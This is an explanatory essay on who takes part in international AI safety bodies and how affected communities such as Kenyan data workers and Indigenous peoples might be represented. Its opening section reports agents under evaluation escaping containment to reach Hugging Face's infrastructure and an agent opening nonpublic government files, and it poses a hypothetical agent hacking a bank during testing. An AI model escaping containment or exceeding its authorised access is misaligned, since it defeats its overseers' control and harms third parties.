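# How affected communities and local actors can be represented in international AI safety processes

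## Which international bodies deal with AI safety, and who takes part?

International AI safety processes are the recurring forums, networks and bodies in which several countries assess the risks of artificial intelligence or try to reduce them. The four main kinds all date from November 2023 or later: a series of summits, a network of government testing bodies, an international scientific report, and two United Nations bodies, one of scientists and one of diplomats. Some produce evidence and others produce declarations, but none issues binding rules. Much of their work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

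The UN and Barbados hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026. One scenario raised there involved an AI agent, which is a model that carries out tasks on its own with access to tools and networks, breaking into a Barbadian bank while a foreign company was testing it. Customers could lose their savings in such an attack. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Prime Minister Mia Mottley said the company should have to pay, and she also wanted her government to have a "kill switch" to cut off the company's models in an emergency.

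Two recent incidents make the example more plausible. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had opened nonpublic files on the country's Medicare statistics portal, although a government review found that the agent had accessed no sensitive personal data. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes both incidents.

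The customer could complain to her bank and perhaps sue in a Barbadian court. None of the international processes would take up her case, and her government does not belong to the one that works on testing models.

### Model risk and deployment risk

Model risk comes from what an AI model can do, such as finding and exploiting flaws in a bank's software. Testers in London can measure much of this risk without knowing anything about Barbados.

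Deployment risk depends on how particular institutions use a system, where they use it, and on whom. Models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, as Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria pointed out around the time of the Bridgetown summit (Berliner Zeitung, *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*). Suppose a chatbot gives sound medical advice in English but bad advice in a creole. The weakness hurts nobody until a clinic uses the chatbot with patients who speak that creole, and a tester who works only in English will never find it.

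The two overlap. The agents that reached Hugging Face needed skill, but also the tools and network access that made the attack possible. Evaluators have begun to deal with this. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes advice that Singapore's AI Safety Institute has published on testing whole systems rather than bare models, with realistic environments and representative data. However, international work on AI safety started with models, and mostly with two model risks.

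### The summits

The first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, dealt mainly with two risks. *Minding the AI Power Gap* (Gruver-Barr and LaForge, 2023) describes them as misuse, where bad actors use AI for biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control, where AI systems break free of their makers. It also objects that most discussion of AI's impacts and regulation was taking place in countries with a combined 1.3 billion people, while low- and middle-income countries, with 6.7 billion people, got little attention.

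South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024, France the third in Paris in February 2025, and India the fourth in New Delhi in February 2026. The fifth will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host the next in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The emphasis has changed with the host. India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit, and Switzerland has put "prosperity and progress for all" first among its priorities for 2027 and trustworthy, safe use second.

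A summit can decide only the wording of a statement, and governments then choose whether to sign it. The Paris statement stresses an "open, multi-stakeholder and inclusive approach" and the need to help developing countries build AI capacity (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The United States refused to sign it and warned that regulation could slow innovation.

The United States, China and dozens of other countries signed the declaration at the New Delhi summit. *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) gave a first count of 86 countries. The declaration contained no concrete commitment to regulate and pointed to several voluntary initiatives. India's government delayed its release by a day to collect more signatures, eNCA (2026) reported. The day before the release, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally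 reject global governance of AI." He evidently did not think the declaration amounted to that. Critics called the text too generic to protect the public, but it is hard to see how so many governments, including one that rejected global governance, would have signed a more specific one.

Okolo (2025), in *A new writing series*, criticises how summit organisers selected participants and the narrow range of country income levels represented at the first three summits. The New Delhi summit was much larger, with tens of thousands of attendees.

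### The Network and its safety institutes

One lasting product of the summits is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to Kenya Daily Monitor's *Kenya Leads Africa's Participation in The International AI Safety Network Launch* (2024), government bodies launched the Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, building on a statement of intent on cooperation in AI safety science that governments had released at Seoul. Its ten members are the United States and Canada in North America; Britain, France and the European Union in Europe; Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia in Asia and the Pacific; and Kenya, the only African member.

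This body has no members from Latin America, and neither China nor India belongs, although India launched its own safety institute in January 2025. By a rough sum of current populations, the member countries have about 1.2 billion people, so the figure in the 2023 complaint is still almost exactly right for this body.

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and develops better ways to test them. Britain set up the first known one in 2023. Now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), it tests the most advanced models for their capabilities and risk of misuse. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and standards.

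An institute needs access to companies' models to do this work. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a non-binding memorandum giving the American institute access to their major models before and after public release, according to Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Once an institute has access to a model, its staff decide what they want to find out, such as whether the model can help with a cyberattack, and choose tests to match. They try to draw out the most the model can do, which evaluators call capability elicitation, then score the results and give the company feedback. The memoranda don't legally require the companies to act on this feedback or to keep sharing their models.

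Access can also end for reasons unrelated to the company. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities had judged them secure. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing its Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

In October, the US restored Britain's access to AI models for testing. Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* relied solely on the Telegraph's report, but Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the change in a speech the next day. When a reporter pressed him on whether the access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models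 Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). Britain has the best-funded institute of this kind in the world, and if Washington can cut off its access, Kenya can hardly expect more secure access.

The Network's members compare methods, but the Network does not license or forbid anything. At the launch, they chose to work on synthetic content, risk assessment and the testing of foundation models, which are general-purpose models on which developers build applications. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* reports that they also agreed on six principles for risk assessments, including "multistakeholder involvement".

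In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to "evolving priorities". The US AI Safety Institute had already become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) notes. The new names are weak evidence of a change in the work, since both bodies continued to evaluate frontier models.

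The Network completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. It gives outside evaluators useful but non-binding advice on topics such as choosing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), making results comparable and keeping logs.

### The scientific report and the UN bodies

Two groups of scientists gather evidence without testing models themselves. The older one, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, writes the International AI Safety Report, which came out of the Bletchley summit. The report reviews published research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and how developers might reduce those risks. It makes no policy recommendations.

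The newer group is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it through Resolution 79/325 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, as AI4D (2026) reported. Its task is to assess the science independently, and it may brief the Assembly up to twice a year. It released its first assessment on 1 July 2026. Bengio also co-chairs this group, with the journalist Maria Ressa.

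The efforts share some participants but are planned largely separately. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026), who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, counts the UK-funded report among several projects that "have been largely moving in isolation". She also mentions a separate, forthcoming Global South report. In her account, the Panel builds the evidence, and a second UN body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, turns it into direction for policymakers.

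The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI before. If that figure is roughly right, the Dialogue widened attendance more than anything before it. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres told the Security Council in November that the Dialogue gives every country a voice in governing AI, while the Panel gives them all the same evidence.

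The Dialogue's mandate is to discuss international cooperation and share best practices and lessons, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, so describing participation as a voice in governing is generous. The Dialogue is open to everyone, but it has no models to test and no power to pass rules. The bodies with hands-on access to frontier models belong to the Network, a group of ten.

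### Where the binding rules are

At the end of November 2026, international rules on AI safety still lagged behind discussion, although many people were trying to change that. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres asked governments at the Bridgetown summit to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) quotes his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, describing the proposal three days earlier: "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Gill said countries could use it to build up their own safety arrangements. The hosts' closing declaration was a political appeal without firm funding.

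Some states and scientists have called for further international measures. Singapore proposed a UN framework convention on AI safeguards in September. Finland and Norway launched A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models the same month, and 32 states and the European Commission had signed it by 20 November. Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026) reports that about 400 scientists asked in October for an international body to oversee containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. All of these remain proposals. The General Assembly scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December to build political support for the next Dialogue in May 2027.

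Technical standards are a partial exception. A study group of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, writes security standards that increasingly cover AI agents. Poorer countries were in the majority at its June 2026 plenary, where 29 of the 42 national delegations came from countries that borrow from the World Bank or are otherwise its clients, 17 of them in sub-Saharan Africa. But a standard can only set out how to do something, while governments decide who must follow it and what happens to those who do not.

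California law and the European Union's AI Act impose binding duties on frontier developers. These rules might have protected the bank's customer in Barbados, but she can't vote for the legislatures that made them.

### Five levels of participation

"Taking part" has meant several different things so far, from sending in a document to appointing a panel. Five levels are worth keeping apart:

1. **Being consulted.** A body asks people for their views and then decides alone what to do with them. The UN invited governments, companies, academics and civil society to send written inputs for the Dialogue.
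2. **Attending.** People are in the room, and may or may not get to speak. Civil society organisations joined the Network's members in Seoul. The Dialogue had one registration for attendees and another for speakers.
3. **Setting the agenda.** People help choose which questions the meeting takes up. Summit hosts have this power, as the Swiss priorities for 2027 show.
4. **Voting.** A participant's agreement counts towards the decision, through a ballot or because the body needs everyone's consent. Every UN member state has a vote in the General Assembly, which created the Panel. Signing a summit declaration is weaker, because a government can refuse, as the United States did in Paris, and the text goes out anyway.
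5. **Being able to complain.** Someone can bring a harm or a decision before a body that has a duty to answer. Nothing in the mandates of the four processes provides for this.

A person can have one level without the others. For example, she can sue a company without ever having a seat on its board, which gives her only the fifth level. An organisation that sends good written evidence to a receptive body may also achieve more than one that attends a summit without speaking.

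It also matters who has each level of participation. Barbados can vote in the General Assembly and co-host a summit with the UN, but the bank's customer can do neither. She depends on her government to raise her problem there, if it knows about the problem and wants to raise it.

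## Who counts as affected, and why should they have a say?

An affected community is a group of people whose lives are changed or put at risk by AI systems or by rules about AI, whether or not they use the systems. The customer of the Barbadian bank belongs to one, and on some definitions almost everyone does. Political theorists have argued for decades about which of these people should have a say. They mostly asked who should vote in a state's elections, but their tests can also apply to an international body that deals with AI.

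### Everyone a decision affects

The all-affected principle is that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to the Roman law code of Justinian. The American political scientist Robert Dahl thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw that it could extend participation beyond a country's borders. A Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that his people should take part in US elections because the results affected them so much.

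The principle also has a logical problem, which the political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, so nobody can draw up the list of voters until the vote is over. Suppose companies may not test AI agents on live networks, and an international body votes on whether to let them. The customer in Barbados should have had a vote if the body allows the tests and she loses her savings, but she had no claim to one if it votes no, because nothing changes for her.

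Goodin's solution, in *Democratically Binding* (2011), is to include everyone who would probably feel the effects of any possible decision on any possible agenda. The agenda matters because whoever sets it can leave out the options that other people need. He wrote in 2007 that taking this principle seriously means "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". The point is still in dispute, and *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) defends the narrower "actually affected" version against him.

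Goodin isn't very worried about including too many people. He argues that people with nothing at stake would vote at random, so their votes would make no difference. That may hold for a global ballot, but a committee has limited seats, and giving one to someone with no stake can exclude someone with a large stake. Goodin accepts that a global ballot isn't feasible, and proposes as a fallback that international law compensate people for the harm others' decisions do to them. Mia Mottley asked for something similar when she said the company should have to pay.

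### Everyone subject to the rules

A government's fishing quota binds only its own fishermen, but it affects all fishermen. Goodin uses this example to argue that being affected matters more than being bound by a rule. The philosopher Nancy Fraser objects that, by the logic of the butterfly effect, everything affects everyone. She prefers the all-subjected principle, which gives people a claim on any governance structure that sets enforceable rules for their dealings with one another. For Fraser, these structures include states and bodies such as the World Trade Organization.

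This currently works badly for AI safety. There are no binding international rules, so on a strict reading nobody is subject to the main international processes or has a claim on them. The EU's AI Act does bind frontier developers, but that would give OpenAI a better claim to a say in it than the bank's customer has, which seems backwards. It is debatable whether a developer also counts as a governance structure. It decides what its models will and won't do for millions of people, but Fraser's main examples are intergovernmental bodies.

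The all-subjected principle, which holds that everyone bound by a law should have a vote on it, would also give many foreigners a vote. Goodin's chapter *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) points out that states claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for terrorism or for counterfeiting their currency.

### Influence in proportion to stake

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) treat being affected as a matter of degree. They propose that people's power in any decision should be proportional to their stake in it. A stake is the difference the available options make to someone's interests, which they understand as human flourishing rather than money. Feeling strongly about an issue isn't enough to give someone a stake. People with no stake get no formal power, and where stakes are roughly equal, as in most national elections, everyone gets an equal vote.

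They support this with a small theorem. Take two options, $x$ and $y$, and let $I_i(x)$ stand for how well person $i$'s interests fare under $x$. Give that person's vote the weight

$$w_i = |f(I_i(x)) - f(I_i(y))|$$

where $f$ is a function that can give extra value to gains for people who are badly off. If everyone votes for their own interests, the option with the higher total of $f(I_i)$ always wins. The votes for $x$ add up what its supporters would gain from it, and the votes for $y$ add up what the others would lose, so $x$ wins only when the gains are larger.

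Suppose a looser rule on testing AI agents would make seven people better off by one unit each and three people worse off by five units each. The rule would pass by seven to three if each person had one vote, but fail by fifteen to seven if votes were weighted by how much each person stood to gain or lose.

Some egalitarians object that people with unequal votes no longer relate to each other as equals. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* rejects this objection. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby (2020) discuss another scheme, which gives everyone the same total voting power and lets them choose which decisions to use it on. If countries used this scheme, Barbados could save its voting power for the few AI questions that matter most to it.

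The bigger problem for AI is measuring the stakes. To weight votes on the testing rule, someone would need to know how likely an agent is to break into a bank and how much damage it would do. Safety institutes exist largely to help produce such estimates, so nobody can determine the stakes before that work begins. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would probably accept rough estimates, since they call their principle a guideline.

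### Four groups

The tests give different results for different people. *AI backlash is brewing* (Institute for Human Rights and Business [IHRB], 2026) reports that communities near data centres face higher utility costs, water stress and environmental damage. For patients who depend on medical translation, the closest evidence is about transcription. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found invented treatments in health records after clinics adopted speech-to-text tools.

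| Group | All-affected | All-subjected | Proportional stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents beside a data centre | Yes, through bills, water and land | Subject to local planners, but not to an AI safety body | Large on where and how to build |
| Workers who label training data | Yes, through pay and conditions | Subject to labour law; to the developer only on a broad reading | Large on standards for data work |
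| Speakers of a language that a medical translation system handles badly | Yes, if a clinic might use it | Subject to health regulators, if they cover the system | Large for patients with no other language, smaller for bilingual ones |
| Everyone exposed to a catastrophic failure | Yes, all of humanity | Only if a body makes enforceable rules that reach everyone | Very large and roughly equal |

For the first three groups, the stake test is the most useful because it ties each group to particular decisions. People who live near data centres have a strong claim to a say in planning rules, but hardly any special claim to a say in how the Network tests models for hacking skills. This is a reason not to invite one "community representative" to speak about everything.

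### When everyone is affected

The last row is much harder. Fung and Gray discuss a similar case from a novel, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. His project affects everyone in the world, so under the all-affected principle everyone should have a say. This is a good reason to object to what the billionaire did, but it doesn't help decide who should sit on a committee.

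The UN's scientific Panel has 40 members, or about one for every 200 million people. The all-affected principle gives everyone a claim to a seat, and weighting those claims by how much each person has at stake doesn't narrow the field much. A rich country might recover from a cyberattack that ruins a poor one, which would justify some extra weight for the poor country, but this difference disappears in a catastrophe that kills everyone. Whoever allocates the seats has to use some other criterion, such as region, population, expertise or a lottery, and should say which one.

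Critics can fairly say that the principle doesn't settle exactly who counts as affected. The best reply is to use the principle for a more limited purpose. Fung and Gray describe using it as a "tripwire": if a decision harms people's important interests and they have no influence over it, something may be wrong and someone should investigate. A testing network with no Latin American members sets off the tripwire whether or not anyone can calculate how many seats Latin America deserves. However, someone still has to decide which interests are important enough to count, and at present summit hosts and existing members mostly make that decision.

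*Defining the demos* (2012) proposes limiting what a group may do to outsiders instead of giving the outsiders a vote. The bank's customer would then need no say in how a Californian company tests its agents, as long as the law kept those agents out of her bank. Such a rule could protect billions of people without adding any seats. But somebody has to set the limits and judge whether companies have kept to them, which again raises the question of who gets a say.

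### Local knowledge and expertise

Even someone who rejects all three principles might want affected people involved for practical reasons. Affected people know things outsiders don't, such as when a chatbot's medical advice goes wrong in a creole. François and colleagues write that the main gaps in AI safety work include scarce multilingual benchmarks and too few ways for the most harmed communities to take part. *Position: The Right to AI* (2025) analyses nine case studies and argues that grassroots participation can reduce biased outcomes, though nine cases can't show how often it does.

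The argument that affected people should have a say because of what they know also supports less than its advocates usually want. A safety institute can learn about a creole by consulting its speakers or paying them to write test questions, without giving them any power over how it uses the answers.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that expertise gives nobody a right to represent other people's interests, even if most people can't judge a technical subject like AI safety. Experts should have influence by persuading those who decide, without getting extra votes. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *Artificial intelligence, the common good, and the democratic deficit in AI governance*, similarly criticises a "technocratic shortcut" that treats political choices as technical ones.

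This reply is strong for questions such as how much risk to accept in exchange for cheaper medicine or faster growth, but weaker for questions that have a right answer, such as whether a test really measured a model's hacking ability. Brighouse and Fleurbaey themselves allow that better-informed people might get more power when everyone's interests are the same. Preventing a catastrophe comes close to that case because almost nobody wants one, but people will still disagree about what to give up to make one less likely.

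### Legitimacy and speed

IHRB separates two problems of legitimacy. Procedural legitimacy is missing when people have no meaningful influence over decisions that affect them, which IHRB illustrates with data centres. Structural legitimacy is missing when a few actors control fast-moving AI capabilities with little oversight, which IHRB illustrates with the restricted release of frontier models.

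Consulting affected people and changing who has the power to decide are separate tasks, and doing one doesn't accomplish the other. A company could negotiate an excellent agreement with a data centre's neighbours and still decide alone when to release a dangerous model. An international body could take over that decision and still consult nobody. When the US government cut off Britain's access to new models in September 2026, the problem was structural, and consultation in London would not have solved it.

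IHRB also writes that companies often consult communities, but that those communities rarely feel heard. It gives no figures for this, so the claim is best read as an informed judgement from an advocacy organisation. It recommends enforceable community benefit agreements, but admits that these depend on bargaining power that many communities lack. It also prefers to call people whose lives AI materially affects "rights-holders" rather than "stakeholders". In human rights work, a rights-holder is anyone with human rights that others have a duty to respect, whether or not they have a legal claim to be consulted or to consent.

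Wider membership might slow decisions, but Fernández (2026) argues in *Can Multilateralism's Legitimacy Crisis Be Fixed with More Representation?* that representation can make institutions more effective, because members are more likely to comply with decisions they helped make. Her main example is the 2008 financial crisis, when the G7 group of rich countries proved too narrow to coordinate a response and leaders turned to the larger G20.

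The G20 is a good example, but it doesn't prove the point that advocates for affected communities need to make. It brought in large emerging economies whose cooperation the G7 needed, but left out Barbados and most of the countries that the crisis hurt. Fernández concedes that a larger membership can make consensus harder, and the New Delhi declaration, which has dozens of signatories but no concrete commitment to regulate, suggests that she is right. A partial solution is to involve many people in writing the rules and fewer in applying them, especially where a verification body has to act quickly on secret information.

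### Accountability, and what governments already do

Affected people can also press decision-makers to account for their decisions, which means explaining them to others who can impose a consequence. This doesn't require a global electorate. Goodin (2010) notes in *Global democracy* that democracy within countries began with limits on arbitrary rule and rulers who had to answer to a limited group. Universal voting rights came very late. If AI governance follows the same path, a complaints body that a few communities can use would be a reasonable place to start.

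The group of people who have a say may not expand by itself, though. Goodin notes in a 2024 chapter that middle-class British men who had recently won the vote were reluctant to share it with poorer men. The ten members of the Network might also be reluctant to give others a say.

Governments can object that they already represent their citizens, and sometimes they do. Mottley raised the bank customer's problem in front of the UN secretary-general, and probably got more attention for it than the customer could have. But in that case the government and the customer wanted the same thing. People living near data centres may face a government that is competing for the investment they oppose, and speakers of a minority language may have little weight in national politics. Fraser adds that dividing the world into states leaves poor people to bring their claims to governments that are often too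 weak to act against powerful foreign companies.

These are good reasons to hear from people outside government, but weaker reasons to give them a vote. Citizens can vote out an elected government, but they may have no way to remove an organisation that claims to speak for them. Extra seats for civil society could also go mostly to groups from rich countries, because those groups can more easily afford staff and flights.

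## Who may speak for a community?

Organisations often speak at international meetings for people who never chose them. Whether anyone should listen to them depends partly on agency, the standing to act and be heard as an actor. People can feature in AI governance for years without agency, as low-paid workers, sources of data or victims mentioned in other people's speeches. Someone who speaks for them can help them gain agency or end up taking their place. Political theorists disagree about how to tell which has happened.

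### Authorisation, accountability and claims

Most theorists start from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which defines representing people as acting in their interest and in a way that responds to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes two formal tests in her account. Authorisation concerns how representatives got their position, for example by election or appointment. Accountability concerns whether people can punish representatives who ignore their wishes, usually by voting them out. Neither test measures how well representatives serve people, since an elected delegate can be ineffective and an uninvited outsider can still get people what they wanted.

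International politics has few elections, so scholars have looked for other constraints. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane list seven, including courts, funders who can withhold money, similar organisations that check each other's work, and fear of a damaged reputation. But most of these give power to someone other than the affected people.

*The Representative Claim* (Saward, 2006) treats representation as a claim that people can accept or dispute, and rejects the idea that elections alone make someone a representative. The maker of a claim tells an audience that a subject stands for an object, which is related to a referent. For example, Prime Minister Mia Mottley (the maker) presented her government (the subject) to the other governments at Bridgetown (part of the audience) as standing for Barbadians who want compensation and a kill switch (the object). The referent is the actual population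 of Barbados.

The object is only a portrait of the referent, and real Barbadians may not recognise themselves in it. They can then dispute the claim, or "read back" in Saward's term, by asking what right the speaker has to tell them what they want. Saward also warns that a claim can silence the people it describes, because an audience that has heard their spokesperson may see no need to hear from them. Almost anyone can make such a claim, including the builders of AI agents that simulate people's views.

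The audience that accepts a claim to speak for a community matters a great deal. The philosopher Wendy Salkin argues that outsiders can turn someone into an informal representative, even without that person's knowledge or against their wishes, by inviting them to stand in for a group or by treating their opinions as the group's. Salkin doesn't count this as authorisation. A summit organiser who invites one Kenyan data worker to a panel has in effect made her a representative of data workers, whatever the others think.

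*Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* explains that if unelected representatives create their own constituency, neither prior authorisation nor later accountability constrains them. Some theorists therefore ask whether the representation empowers the people it concerns. An organiser can hardly know that in advance, but could at least check whether those people have a practical way to object.

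### The people in the room

An organiser might respond to these doubts by inviting members of affected communities. Pitkin thought that judging representatives by their resemblance to a group left no room for accountability. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò worries instead about how people gain access to such meetings in the first place.

In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, Táíwò describes a journalist who offered him a story because he is Black and she isn't. The story was about a poor community, and he had never lived in one. His parents had entered the United States as skilled workers, which helped him get into good schools and obtain a university post. The advantages that set him apart from the people in the story had also led to his conversation with the journalist. He argues that deferring to whoever is present contributes to "elite capture", in which a group's most advantaged members control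 its political agenda and resources.

AI summits filter speakers in much the same way. A speaker usually needs good English, a visa, time off work and a contact among the organisers, and a data worker who has all of these is probably not typical.

Táíwò would rather create new forums than allocate attention within existing ones. His example is Flint, Michigan, where the city manager who led the switch to a contaminated water supply was African-American, like many of the residents the water poisoned. State officials insisted that the water was safe. Residents recruited scientists with laboratories, gave their neighbours sampling kits and showed that the official report was wrong. The state later agreed to a $600 million settlement.

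He concedes that deference is often better than what came before it, and that the person deferred to may well know more than the others in the room. Someone with ten seats to fill next month can't wait for a new institution. Jane Mansbridge, a political scientist, argues that representatives from a group are most useful when its members distrust the authorities or haven't yet worked out what their interests are. Both conditions are common in AI governance.

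### Governments

An elected government meets Pitkin's two tests better than anyone else, because its voters chose it and can remove it. Many governments at the UN would fail both, but a country keeps its seat whether or not it holds competitive elections.

Kenya's government is elected and takes part in the Network of safety institutes, yet some Kenyans who work on AI say it doesn't speak for them. Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labelers Association, told the AI Now Institute that President William Ruto was giving away the labour of educated young Kenyans to please technology executives, when he should have demanded a high price for it. HapaKenya's *Kenyan gig workers demand Global protections at Geneva ILO Summit* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a coalition of seven African labour organisations, including hers, launched a petition demanding that the government side with its citizens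 against multinational platforms.

The same campaigners still needed the government. The Standard's *Kenyan platform workers demand protection against exploitation* (2026) reports that Wycliffe Alutalala of the Africa Tech Workers Movement asked Kenya's delegation at the International Labour Conference in Geneva to champion AI's "invisible workforce." The government has given these workers some attention. Radio Generation's *data annotation news* describes a Kenyan proposal that would hold AI companies and outsourcing firms to local standards on safety, fair treatment and wellbeing.

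An election is a blunt way to settle such a dispute. Kenyans choose a president every five years, and they weigh prices, jobs, corruption and much else when they vote. A data worker who dislikes the government's AI policy has one vote among millions.

### International NGOs

Founders or a board usually choose the head of an international non-governmental organisation (NGO), and a board or major funder can force that person out. The people the NGO speaks about can usually do neither, which puts the NGO in the weakest position on both of Pitkin's tests. Governments that dispute an NGO's standing almost always point this out.

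Outsiders can still have good reasons to speak for a group. Salkin lists five: the group can't get into the forum, speaking would burden its members too heavily, the audience would unfairly discount what they said, they have asked an outsider to speak for them, or speaking publicly would expose them to serious harm. Several of these reasons can apply to data workers at once. Many have signed strict non-disclosure agreements, and their employers can stop giving them work.

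NGOs can also help people speak for themselves. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, published its interview with Kinyua before the New Delhi summit and let her make the argument. It also helped fund the launch of her association. This is better than speaking on her behalf, but AI Now still decided whom to interview, and its readers could not tell how many data workers agreed with her.

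NGOs could also make a more modest claim. John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer argue that international organisations, which are unelected and affect far too many people to include them all, are better understood as representing discourses, meaning shared ways of understanding an issue. An NGO could then say that it brings an argument nobody else is making. This would be more honest for most NGOs, since listeners can judge an argument without asking who voted for it.

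### Kenyan data workers

Data workers label and correct the material that developers use to train AI systems, and often check the systems' output. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, Koebler (2026) reports that many earn only a few dollars a day. One of them, Michael Geoffrey Asia, spent eight hours a day annotating pornography and then worked a second job as the human behind AI sex chatbots. He is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which wants better pay, mental health care and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements.

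The Data Labelers Association began as a collective that ten data workers formed at the end of 2023, according to Arets in *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*. They hoped to start a trade union, but that proved difficult in Kenya, so they founded an association instead and launched it in February 2025. Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association* reports 339 members after the first week, and Arets reports 800 within a few months.

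Members authorise an organisation to speak for them by joining it, and most summit speakers have no similar authorisation. It is less clear what the members authorised. Kinyua, in *Organizing Across Borders*, describes regular meetings and a structure that workers built from the bottom up, but not how members elect or remove their officers. Most members also keep their membership secret because they fear the platforms. A secret member can resign, but can't easily stand for office or publicly contradict the president.

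Táíwò's argument applies here too. All ten founders had trained other data workers, which gave them thousands of contacts and helps to explain the association's fast growth. Trainers probably had more experience and better connections than the people they trained. Nobody has counted Kenya's data workers, so nobody knows how typical the members are, though the association has begun research on who the workers are. Kinyua told AI Now that the association represents "the people who are powering artificial intelligence". A safer claim is that it represents its members and has good evidence about many others.

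Outside money is a further complication. Ephantus Kanyugi, another founder, told Arets that he and his colleagues had paid for everything themselves, but Kinyua thanks three foreign organisations for helping to fund the launch. Perhaps Kanyugi meant the running costs. The sums were evidently small, and a poor workers' group that refuses all outside money may be unable to meet. But if a few foreign funders paid most of the bills, they could influence the association more than its members do.

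A registered union would have a stronger position, because Kenyan law requires an employer to recognise a union that represents a simple majority of the workers eligible to join. On 1 May 2023, more than 150 content moderators, who remove violent and sexual material from online platforms, resolved to register one (Musau, 2023, *Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT content moderators in Kenya finally unionise*). Later that year, Context's *Mental trauma* found that fear and bureaucracy were holding back the effort.

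The companies don't openly dispute the workers' right to organise. Sama, an outsourcing company that employed moderators for Facebook, said it would "happily engage" with a union, according to BusinessLIVE's *African content moderators push big tech on rights in union move* (2023). The dispute is more about who is accountable to the workers. Facebook's owner, Meta, argued that Kenyans couldn't sue it in Kenya because it had no official presence there, and many platforms treat their workers as independent contractors, which leaves them no employer to bargain with. The coalition in Geneva demanded employee status and a way to settle disputes in the country where the work is done. Without those, even a legitimate representative chosen by the workers may have nobody to negotiate with.

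### Indigenous peoples

Indigenous peoples claim that, as peoples with their own institutions, they have a right to be consulted and, in many cases, to refuse. They claim to be rights-holders in a stronger sense than the one IHRB applies to everyone whose life AI materially affects, and they reject being treated as one more interest group in need of a seat.

The main basis for letting communities choose who speaks for them is the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007 by 144 votes to 4. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it but later endorsed it. Article 18 gives Indigenous peoples the right to take part in decisions that would affect their rights, through representatives they choose by their own procedures. Inviting a well-known Indigenous academic to a summit does not satisfy Article 18 unless her people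 chose her.

Article 19 requires states to consult Indigenous peoples in good faith, through their own representative institutions, "in order to obtain their free, prior and informed consent" before adopting laws or administrative measures that may affect them. Free means without pressure, prior means before the decision, and informed means with a proper understanding of what is at stake. For example, a government planning a programme to record an Indigenous language for speech technology would have to ask for consent before recording starts and explain whether companies will be able to train commercial models on the recordings.

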